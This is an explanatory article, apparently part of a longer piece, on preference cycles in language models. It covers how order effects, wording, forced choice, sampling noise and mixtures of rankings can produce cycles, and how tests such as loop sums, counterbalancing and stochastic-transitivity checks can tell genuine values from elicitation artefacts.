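# Cyclic preferences in learned agents: telling values from elicitation artefacts

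## What a preference cycle is and how one is elicited from a learned agent

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise preferences that leads back to the option it started from, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Both people and learned agents show such cycles. A learned agent is a system whose choices come from training rather than from an explicitly written goal. Large language models are convenient learned agents to study because researchers can ask them to choose between options.

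Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable collision. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, with a strong preference, the old woman rather than the athlete. So whichever of the three the car hits, the model would have chosen to sacrifice one of the other two instead.

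The model may give weight to occupation in one pair and to age in another, in which case the cycle accurately reflects its values. The cycle may also come from the wording of the question, a few random answers, or a blend of several consistent rankings. A developer who mistakes real values for noise will replace the three judgements with a ranking that contradicts at least one of them, while one who makes the opposite mistake may build a product around a cycle that would have disappeared under a different prompt.

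### Preferences, gaps and utility functions

A preference relation records, for pairs of options, which one an agent prefers. A preference for x over y is usually written x ≻ y, and indifference between them is written x ~ y. In *Utility Engineering*, a study of whether language models have coherent values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z, x ≻ z.

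Indifference is easy to confuse with incomparability. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by niplav, distinguishes them using the relation "at least as good as". An agent is indifferent between x and y if it holds each to be at least as good as the other, and finds them incomparable if it holds neither to be. In a graph with options as dots and preferences as arrows, two indifferent options are joined by arrows in both directions, while two incomparable options have no arrow between them.

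A utility function assigns each option a number so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Such a function always exists for coherent preferences over a finite list, and only the order of the numbers matters. It cannot exist for preferences that form a cycle, because the numbers would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which makes U(A) greater than itself. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no view on A against C also violates transitivity, but unlike with a cycle, we can still assign numbers that match every preference it has.

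### From a list of options to log-odds

Researchers can't read a language model's preference relation directly, so they infer it by elicitation. Elicitation is any procedure that produces evidence of preference: forced choice, rating, pricing, or observed action. Most work on cycles uses forced choice.

Elicitation begins with a list of options. Chawla and colleagues used four lists of 50 items each: people in Moral Machine scenarios, jokes, US cities (which has more inhabitants?) and radioactive isotopes (which has the longer half-life?). Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of states of the world, including the gift of a pet parrot and a legal right for AIs to own property. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, and Chawla's team asked about all of them. Five hundred make 124,750, so Mazeika's team used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative. This method requires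 fewer questions but will miss any cycle that includes an unasked pair.

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* presents an Option A and an Option B, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Because "neither" is not an allowed answer, the prompt imposes completeness even on an agent whose preferences are incomplete. A model with no view on a pair must still pick. Random picks look like indifference in the record, while a default, such as choosing the option it read first, looks like a preference. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a comparison of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on twelve tasks, reports that both models frequently refused to choose between tasks they disfavoured when they could answer in free text. A structured format concealed these refusals by forcing a selection on the same pairs.

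The next step is to repeat each question, because language models generate text by random sampling and may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Chawla and colleagues presented every pair under four wordings of the instructions and in both orders, and sampled each of the eight conditions equally often. They labelled the two items with randomly drawn letters, in case the model favoured a particular label. They discarded any reply that named neither item, and kept only the final choice from models that reason before they answer.

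What remains is a table of counts, and dividing the wins of one option by the total for the pair gives an estimated choice probability p. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p divided by 1 − p. They equal zero for an even split, are positive when the first option wins more often, and change sign when the two options swap places. (If one option wins every time the log-odds are infinite; a common remedy adds half a win to each side.) Here are invented figures for a model that answers each of three questions 100 times:

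| Pair | Wins of the first option | Wins of the second | Probability of the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B against C | 65 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C against A | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | 1.73 |

If an analyst draws an arrow in each pair towards the option chosen more often, the arrows form a cycle. The arrows don't show the size of each majority, so a split of 51 to 49 looks the same as a split of 99 to 1.

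### The Bradley–Terry model and the loop sum

The standard way to turn such counts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option one fixed score, here a, b and c, and sets

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The log-odds of choosing A over B are then a − b, the difference between their scores. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1.2 and 0.5, the log-odds are 0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C, and −1.5 for C over A, which correspond to probabilities of about 69%, 67% and 18%. The sum of these three log-odds, called the loop sum, is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 0. It is zero for any scores, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) cancels term by term. In the table above, the loop sum is 0.85 + 0.62 + 1.73 = 3.20, so no three scores can reproduce those answers.

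*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from preference data, explains that if one response outscores a second and the second outscores a third, the first must also outscore the third. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore never shows a cycle, even when the data contain one. Fitted to the table, it would rank the options by their total wins: C (120), B (95), A (85). Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the model being tested chose A over B and B over C in most trials.

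A large loop sum does not establish that preferences are cyclic. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The majority preferences give the order A, B, C, with no cycle, yet the loop sum is 2.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 3.99, larger than that of the real cycle in the table. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits paired-comparison data into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. An actual cycle appears when the cyclic part dominates. In this example, the cyclic part is 1.33 for each of the three comparisons around the loop. For C over A, the linear part is −1.74, which outweighs the cyclic part, so the model still chooses A over C more often than not.

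The loop sum can also differ from zero because the Bradley–Terry rule does not fit the agent's choices. Mazeika and colleagues instead fit a Thurstonian model, in which each option's utility is drawn from a bell curve around a fixed mean. If neighbouring options in such a model differ by one standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, the choice rates are about 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 98% for A over C. The loop sum is then roughly −0.42, even though the agent's preferences are not cyclic. So although three majorities in a circle always give a nonzero loop sum, a nonzero loop sum can also occur without a circle.

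### Who needs an answer, and how they can go wrong

Stable preferences also matter to people who want to act on an agent's behalf. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, which is motivated by the welfare of AI systems, points out that nobody can satisfy an agent's preferences unless they stay reasonably stable over time. In its tests, the Bradley–Terry ratings of the tasks kept the same sign across both models and both response formats, but their sizes changed, for some tasks so much that the two formats' confidence intervals did not overlap. The agreement in sign is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because ten of the twelve tasks were the five most and five least preferred in an earlier test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, and almost any procedure should distinguish tasks as different as a water filter for poor regions and a lethal virus.

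Others want to predict the agent or trade with it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites earlier work which found that intransitive orderings in language models are open to money pumps, sequences of trades that the model accepts one by one and that are certain to leave it worse off. The source of the cycle matters to a trader because a cycle that stems from the agent's values should reappear when the offer is reworded, while one that stems from a fixed prompt can be perfectly reliable under that prompt but useless elsewhere.

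A low rate of cycles gives auditors only limited assurance when they have to tell a developer or a regulator what a system prefers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle in a randomly drawn triple fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. But 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so a rate just under 1% would still leave some 200,000 cycles. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also notes that a transitive order, which has no cycles, does not guarantee coherent amounts. The paper presents an audit for preferences that models state in dollars, which tests whether a single utility function can fit the answers to all the types of question at once. Across six models and three domains, the answers to different types of question were persistently inconsistent with one another.

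All of these people face the same two errors. The first is to dismiss as a mistake something the agent actually values. *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, an Alignment Forum essay, gives the example of a traveller who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. The traveller keeps paying to go around the same circle, which can look like a waste of money to someone who doesn't know the reasons. A helper who ranked the cities and kept the traveller in the top one would save the fares, but would keep the traveller from what they want in the other two.

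The opposite error is to treat an elicitation artefact as a value. An elicitation artefact is a feature of the recorded preferences that comes from the procedure and disappears when the procedure changes in ways that should not matter. A welfare researcher makes this error by giving a model the tasks it "prefers" when the preference was for a response format. An auditor makes it by reporting a troubling value that one prompt created, and the developer may then train the model against a value it never had. An auditor can also err the other way, by approving a model based on its average preferences. As Chawla and colleagues observe, a user receives one sampled response, and the average can look stable while individual responses differ in what they favour.

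Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. A rule that discards every cycle that changes under rewording will also discard preferences that rightly depend on the situation the words describe. Keeping every repeatable cycle, however, means keeping artefacts that the prompt produces consistently.

### Where the question comes from

The problem in this form comes from *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft with a different aim. In it, niplav imagines an agent that reliably displays cycles in its actions, and asks how one might trade with it, help it, exploit it or predict it. niplav proposes representing the agent's preferences as a directed graph and finding the consistent ranking that requires the fewest changes to the graph. A parenthetical remark notes that some actions may only look inconsistent because the observer has described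 the options with odd abstractions, and that detecting which actions really come from inconsistent preferences "is considered a separate problem here".

The longer essay that followed compares several such resolution methods and also takes the graph as given. It measures consistency by the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which are completeness, transitivity and two conditions on gambles. In a summary, niplav (2023) says that the essay uses these axioms for convenience and does not endorse them as an ideal of rationality. That leaves room for an agent whose cycle is not a defect. But the methods use only the arrows in the graph, so they cannot distinguish an arrow that comes from a habit of picking the first option from one that comes from a preference.

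## Cycles produced by the way the question is asked

A tendency to pick the first option can produce a cycle even in an agent whose preferences are consistent. Suppose an agent gives A a score of 0.4, B a score of 0.2 and C a score of 0, follows the Bradley–Terry rule, and adds a bonus of 1 in log-odds to whichever option it reads first. An analyst asks it to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A, with the options presented in those orders. The log-odds of the first option are 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 in the first two questions and −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 in the third, so it wins with probabilities of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.65. The agent therefore usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The loop sum is 3, three times the bonus, because the score differences cancel and leave only the bonuses.

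A change in choice that depends on which option comes first is an order effect. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking about each pair equally often in both orders:

| Comparison | Log-odds, first-named option shown first | Log-odds, first-named option shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
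| Loop sum | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The cycle runs the other way in the second column, which is a warning sign that it comes from the way the question is asked. The bonus raises the log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so averaging the log-odds over the two orders leaves only the true difference in scores.

The same agent can also look consistent. If the analyst always puts the options in alphabetical order, the agent chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, and these choices show no sign of a bias. There are eight ways to order the options within the three pairs, and in two of them each option comes first exactly once. Those two produce a cycle here, so an analyst who picked one order per pair at random would find a cycle a quarter of the time. The bonus can reverse a choice only if it outweighs the gap in scores, so cycles of this type appear mainly among options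 of similar value.

Many studies pool the raw choices from both orders instead of averaging log-odds. Under a fixed bonus, pooling preserves the direction of a preference but makes it look weaker. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether language models favour text written by language models, gives the example of a judge that picks the first text regardless of content 80% of the time and otherwise picks the model-written text 90% of the time. After pooling, this judge appears to favour model-written text only 58% of the time. Averaging its log-odds would give about 77%, which is still below 90% because the judge ignores the content in most trials rather than adding a fixed bonus.

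### Order effects in language-model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether such judgements are transitive. They took three models at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair of their responses to roughly 800 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. They ran every comparison twice in each order, averaged the resulting probabilities, and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

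GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it judged differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every case. These figures include patterns that are not cycles, such as A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which an order effect can produce from consistent scores. If the bonus in the example above were 2 instead of 1, the pooled choice rates would be 52.1% for A over B, 52.1% for B over C and 54.2% for A over C, which is a violation under the tie rule. When Xu and colleagues dropped the rule, the rate for closely matched models fell to 2.9% with GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. So most of the violations, especially those of the weaker judge, involved ties.

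In the triple of closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 68 instructions. On 67 of these, at least one of the three comparisons changed direction when the responses swapped places. Violations occurred on about 11% of all order-sensitive instructions, but on only 0.5% of the 217 instructions where all three choices stayed the same after the swap. This association doesn't prove that the order effect caused each violation, since responses of similar quality make both more likely.

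Counterbalancing reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the closely matched models. These reductions are relative to a random order for each pair, so they don't show what counterbalancing gains over a fixed order. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations rose slightly. That judge mostly picked by position, so averaging its answers across the two orders gave a probability close to 50% and produced many ties.

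Counterbalancing may also have affected the overall ranking of models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. They then drew one judgement at random from the four for each comparison, and a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Using a single judgement removed both the counterbalancing and the repeated calls, so the loss of either could explain the cycle.

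A fixed bonus within each pair can't explain the cycles that remained after counterbalancing, since pooling both orders preserves the direction of every preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the responses are close in quality, so its choices form a cycle. The data are also compatible with small random errors when responses are nearly tied.

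Step-by-step reasoning reduced order effects but increased violations. When the judge explained its reasoning before choosing, the number of closely matched instructions without an order effect rose from 217 to 301, while the number with a violation rose from 68 to 153. Without the tie rule, violations rose from 23 to 47, so ties can't explain the whole increase. An auditor who checked only for order effects would have concluded that reasoning made the judge more consistent.

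Xu and colleagues think that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which conflict across pairs. Reasoning may also turn near ties into firm choices. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that on one benchmark the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. A nearly indifferent judge that always commits to whatever its reasoning happens to favour will give a definite answer to all three questions. If those answers are effectively coin flips, they form a cycle a quarter of the time.

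### Order effects in newer models

Both of Xu's judges date from 2023. More recent studies still find order effects, though their size varies greatly between models and tasks. Across the 27 runs analysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between texts, order decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports little position bias for most models when they choose from randomly ordered lists, and more for humans on the same task.

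The most direct measurement comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026). Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two investment portfolios with the same expected return and risk. An unbiased agent would split its choices evenly. Nine of the twelve gave one option more than 95% of the probability on average. Even the most balanced model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the probability about 58% to 42%.

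The same models ranked different portfolios quite consistently. Buchanan and Foster averaged the log-odds over both orders, as in the example above, then checked triples in which the first two choices implied a ranking. The third choice agreed with that ranking in 86% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, at least 95% for every other model, and 100% for four of them. Because these figures come from averaged data, they don't show how many cycles a single order would have produced. The task was also easy in that each portfolio consisted of just two numbers.

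Order seems to matter most when an agent has little other basis for choosing. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested how the format of two contradictory specifications (formal notation, ordinary language or examples) affected which one a model followed. Order had little effect in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, between two formats that the models favoured about equally, the preference for the second option became much stronger. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce position bias on multiple-choice exam questions. This may be consistent with the near-total bias on identical portfolios, because a better model is more likely to find the right answer to an exam question but still has no basis for choosing between identical options.

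The bonus varies even within one model, so an analyst can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. In the text comparisons above, order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written, but only 26% of its choices about the others. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, but the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes-or-no question. Counterbalancing can handle this variation if the analyst does it separately for every pair and every format.

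### Labels, wording and forced choice

A preference for a label can be mistaken for an order effect. In most prompts Option A comes first, so swapping the contents of the two options changes both the position and the letter of each. Counterbalancing then removes the combined bias but does not show whether it came from position or letter. Separating the two effects requires varying the letters independently of the order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) did this for lists of up to 160 candidates by reversing the index numbers, and found that models favoured early positions rather than particular numbers.

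Label effects appear to be smaller than order effects in recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that it made no difference which letter stood for which answer, and Buchanan and Foster saw no meaningful difference when they replaced A and B with random labels. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term rewards, found a partial exception. Most models gave nearly the same answers when the labels changed from a and b to x and y, but several model families became less stable at the time horizons where order effects were also largest. Using random letters takes little effort and guards against any label effect that remains.

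Mixing wordings can produce a cycle even when the agent ranks the options consistently under each wording. Suppose one wording draws attention to cost and leads an agent to rank the options A, B, C, while another draws attention to safety and leads it to rank them C, B, A. If the analyst asks about A and B and about B and C in the first wording, and about C and A in the second, the agent will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This can easily happen when software paraphrases every question afresh, or when someone merges two datasets. Analysts can avoid the problem by asking about all three pairs in every wording, as Chawla and colleagues did with their four versions of the instructions.

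Forced choice can produce a cycle even when an agent has no preference. If an agent is indifferent between three options and picks the first by default, its answers to the circular questions from the start of this section will form a cycle in which each preference is recorded at 100%, the maximum strength. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models use order effects to express indifference. If a model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, it chooses each outcome once, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. In support, they report that utility models predict choices better when the choices are averaged over both orders.

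Their result supports counterbalancing, but it doesn't show what the order effect means. Averaging would also improve the predictions if the bias hid a weak preference. With a bonus of 4, an agent whose true preference for A over B is 55% would choose A in only 50.4% of pooled trials, and most experiments couldn't distinguish that from indifference.

An alternative to forcing a choice is to let the agent say that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of replies were one of these two. Much of what a forced choice records as preference may therefore be indifference or a conditional view. However, models can also give the extra answers by default. Gemma 3 4B replied "Equal Preference"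 about 70% of the time, and some Mistral models gave a neutral answer in nearly every realistic scenario. "Depends" also differs from indifference, since an agent may have strong preferences that vary between situations.

Letting Xu's judge declare ties didn't make it more transitive. Xu and colleagues tested this together with step-by-step reasoning, and the number of instructions without an order effect fell from 301 to 210. Violations fell slightly under the tie rule, from 153 to 144, but rose from 47 to 92 without it. Many of the additional violations may not be cycles, because declared ties can break transitivity without forming one. A study that allows ties should report strict cycles separately.

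### Preference reversal

People often express different preferences when they choose between two things than when they put a price on each. Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described this, known as preference reversal, in 1971, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought it to economists' attention in 1979. As *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) recounts, subjects chose between a fairly safe bet and a riskier one, and also stated what each was worth to them. Many more people chose the safe bet than gave it the higher value.

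*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces an example from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler with two bets. The safe bet offers an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and the long shot offers a 1/9 chance of winning $40. Someone might choose the safe bet but price it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. Adding a third option, $4 in cash, turns these answers into a cycle. The person chose the safe bet over the long shot, their $5 price for the long shot implies that they prefer it to $4, and their $3.50 price for the safe bet implies that they prefer $4 to it.

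Only one of these three preferences comes from a choice. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman filled in the other two by asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed cash sum that lay between the two prices. There are four possible results for someone who has chosen the safe bet over the long shot but priced the long shot higher:

| Long shot or cash? | Safe bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
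|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | The choices themselves form a cycle | About 10% |
| Cash | Cash | The price of the long shot is too high | About two thirds |
| Long shot | Safe bet | The price of the safe bet is too low | About 6% |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices are wrong | About 18% |

In roughly nine out of ten cases, the cycle disappeared once every comparison was a choice. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) summarises the 1990 explanation that people give more weight to the possible payoff when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found the same pattern with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one.

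Calling a price "too high" assumes that the choices are correct. One could equally say that the prices are correct and that people choose too cautiously when offered a guaranteed sum. Either way, someone whose choices are transitive does not have cyclic preferences merely because their prices imply a different order.

### Prices and stated values in language models

The same comparison is possible for language models. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read a short description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If each item has one dollar value, the difference between the maximum prices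 for two items, adjusted for their listed prices, should equal that price change.

Answers to the two types of question differed by more than sampling error could explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured different offers, so the flight a shopping assistant bought would depend on how its developer had phrased the question. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

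Answers agreed more often about which offer was better when they came from a single type of question. The study compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer, which is a loop sum in dollars. Across all six models, the direct answer and the sum clearly favoured different offers in 7 of 576 comparisons. This happened in 19 of 288 comparisons between the two types of question. As with the human bets, most of the reversals came from mixing questions. The dollar amounts were less consistent, failing to add up in 6% to 69% of comparisons even within one type. The study used only one wording for each type of question, and the models were estimating another person's preferences, so their own preferences might behave differently.

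Related research compares models' stated preferences, meaning what they endorse in general, with their revealed preferences, meaning what they choose in particular situations. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model, once from direct comparisons of the values and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. How well the two rankings agreed depended on which answers were allowed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both the comparisons and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in the comparisons, because the ranking then left out weak preferences. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices remained.

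The study's results show how an analyst could create cycles by combining stated and revealed preferences, though the study didn't count cycles. If a model says that it values truthfulness over privacy and privacy over creativity, and then puts creativity before truthfulness in a dilemma, a graph that combines all three preferences will contain a cycle. Since the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends so heavily on the permitted answers, such a cycle is weak evidence about the model's values.

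It can also be appropriate for a model to answer a general question and a specific scenario differently. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) posed 23 general questions to several models, in ten paraphrases each, followed by specific scenarios. Between the general questions and the scenarios, the share of answers that followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one scenario, a car would swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, and in another it would hit two. A model that swerves only in the first scenario has changed its answer because swerving in the second would hit twice as many people, so the change is not an artefact of how the question was asked.

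### Testing for an elicitation artefact

All of these cycles depend on something that changes between comparisons. In the first example, A appears first when compared with B and second when compared with C. In preference reversal, one comparison is made by choosing and the other two by pricing. An analyst can test for such an artefact by making the conditions the same for all three pairs and checking whether the cycle remains.

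To test whether order, labels or wording produced a cycle, the analyst asks about every pair in every combination of the three. Three pairs, two orders, two assignments of labels and four wordings make 48 prompts. The analyst repeats each prompt often enough to keep sampling noise small, then averages the log-odds for each pair, giving every combination equal weight. If the averages no longer form a cycle, the original cycle was an artefact of how the questions were asked. Prices, ratings and choices are on different scales, so averaging them makes little sense. The analyst should instead complete the loop with one type of question and then with another, as Tversky and his colleagues did for choices.

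It is best to combine the results from both orders before choosing a winner. Suppose a judge picks A with 90% probability when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives a clear preference for A, but an analyst who kept only the two verdicts would record a tie, because each option won once. Wang and colleagues distinguish these two procedures and point out that keeping only the most likely verdict discards information about how strong a preference is.

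The case for the test is partly mathematical. A bonus for position or label counts for an option in half the trials and against it in the other half, so it cancels, even if the bonus differs from pair to pair. If some options benefit more than others from coming first, some of the bias remains, but it acts like a small change in those options' scores and can't create a cycle. Only a bias that depends on both the particular combination of options and which of them comes first can still create one. The case also rests on the assumption that a preference between two options should not depend on features unrelated to either, which needs its own defence.

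The main limitation of averaging is that it can hide preferences that really depend on context. For example, an assistant might prefer short answers when a request sounds urgent and detailed answers otherwise, with log-odds of 1.5 in each direction. If the analyst treats urgency as only a matter of wording, the log-odds average to zero and the assistant looks indifferent, although it has a strong preference in both situations.

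Pooling raw choices across wordings can also create a cycle that none of the wordings contains. Suppose an agent ranks three options A, B, C under the first wording, B, C, A under the second and C, A, B under the third, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 each time. The pooled choices favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each about 53% of the time. Averaging the log-odds gives zero for every pair, which avoids the false cycle but wrongly suggests the agent has no preferences. An analyst should therefore report the results for each wording alongside the average.

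## Sampling noise, mixed orderings and stable cycles

Even when an analyst asks every question under the same conditions, a cycle can appear by chance. Suppose an agent has no preferences and flips a fair coin whenever it has to choose between two options. Three comparisons can turn out in eight equally likely ways, and two of the eight are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the same loop in reverse), so about a quarter of all triples will form a cycle. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, so this agent will show about 4,900 cycles. Asking each question 21 times and taking the majority answer doesn't lower the expected number, because the majority is equally likely to favour either option.

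If an agent is just guessing, the total number of cycles varies little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 61, so a count of 4,000 would be strong evidence that the agent isn't guessing. A high count gives very little information, because no set of choices among 50 options can contain more than 5,200 cycles. Counting cycles can therefore show that an agent is more consistent than random guessing, but not that the cycles are real. To show that, an analyst has to look at how lopsided the majorities are.

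Agents with consistent but weak preferences produce false cycles too. Suppose an agent follows the Bradley–Terry rule and chooses A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time, and therefore A over C 60% of the time. With 21 trials per pair, the majorities form a cycle in about 17% of experiments. This falls to about 4% with 101 trials and is negligible with 1,001. More trials remove cycles caused by weak preferences, but not those caused by true indifference.

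### One ranking with noise

Two conditions describe how choice rates should behave when an agent has one ranking but applies it imperfectly. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the agent chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, the rate for A over C is at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. Rates of 80% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one.

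The weak condition holds for any agent that has one strict ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair. The strong condition also depends on the kind of noise. Suppose the agent adds a random amount to each option's score every time it chooses, and picks the option with the higher total. If these amounts are independent and come from the same distribution for every option, the choice rate depends only on the gap between the two scores. When A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley–Terry and standard Thurstonian models both work this way.

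If some options are noisier than others, the strong condition can fail even though the agent has only one ranking. Let A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with bell-curve noise whose standard deviation is 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. The agent then chooses A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% of the time, and A over C only 74% of the time. An agent might behave like this if it understands two of the options well and has only a vague idea of the third.

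Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show how the two conditions relate to a cycle. Suppose the log-odds have a linear part that favours A over B by α, B over C by α and A over C by 2α, and a cyclic part of size β that runs from A to B to C and back to A. The log-odds are then α + β for A over B, α + β for B over C, and 2α − β for A over C. The strong condition holds if α is more than twice β, and the weak condition holds if α is more than half of β. If α is less than half of β, the majorities form a cycle. The earlier example with rates of 90%, 90% and 60% has an α of 0.87 and a β of 1.33, so it meets the weak condition but not the strong one.

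Detecting a cyclic part takes much less data than finding which options cause it. One true cycle among A, B and C also gives a nonzero loop sum to every triple that contains two of those options. With 50 options that is another 141 triples, so counting inconsistent triples greatly exaggerates the number of separate cycles. Singh and Davidov illustrate the problem with a season of English Premier League football, in which each pair of teams met twice. They could clearly reject a single scale of team strength (p < 0.001). But one standard method for locating the cycles found none, while their own method found three, including one among Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United. In their simulations, no method reliably recovered the exact cycles without many comparisons per pair.

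A test on the whole table of choices can also miss a cycle. Singh and Davidov's tests for a cyclic part are more powerful than the classical test, which counts circular triples. But their power depends on the average size of the cyclic part across all pairs, so a single strong cycle becomes harder to detect as the number of options grows. An auditor worried about three particular options should test those three directly.

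Most tests of transitivity assume that it holds and look for violations. Finding none is weak evidence for transitivity, since the analyst may have run too few trials to detect one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) starts from the assumption that transitivity fails. Its test measures how far the data are from the nearest pattern that violates weak stochastic transitivity, and supports transitivity only if that distance is large enough.

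Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 60 of 100 trials, B over C in 60, and A over C in 70. The cycle from A to B to C and back to A would require only the third majority to disappear, and the evidence for that majority scores 16.5 on Toyoda's scale. The reverse cycle would require the first two majorities to disappear, and their combined score is 8.1. The smaller score exceeds the critical value of 4.23, so the analyst can conclude at the 5% level that the weak condition holds. The agent with rates of 55%, 55% and 60% also has transitive preferences, but it would typically score only about 2 after 100 trials per pair, which is too low to support that conclusion.

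With more than three options, the test uses the smallest value over all triples, and Toyoda proves that the critical value does not depend on the number of options. However, one nearly tied triple is enough to prevent a positive result for the whole list.

### Mixtures of rankings

An agent may also have several consistent rankings and draw one at random each time it chooses. Suppose it is equally likely to use A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A comes before B in the first and third rankings, B before C in the first and second, and C before A in the second and third. The agent therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although none of its rankings contains a cycle. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785.

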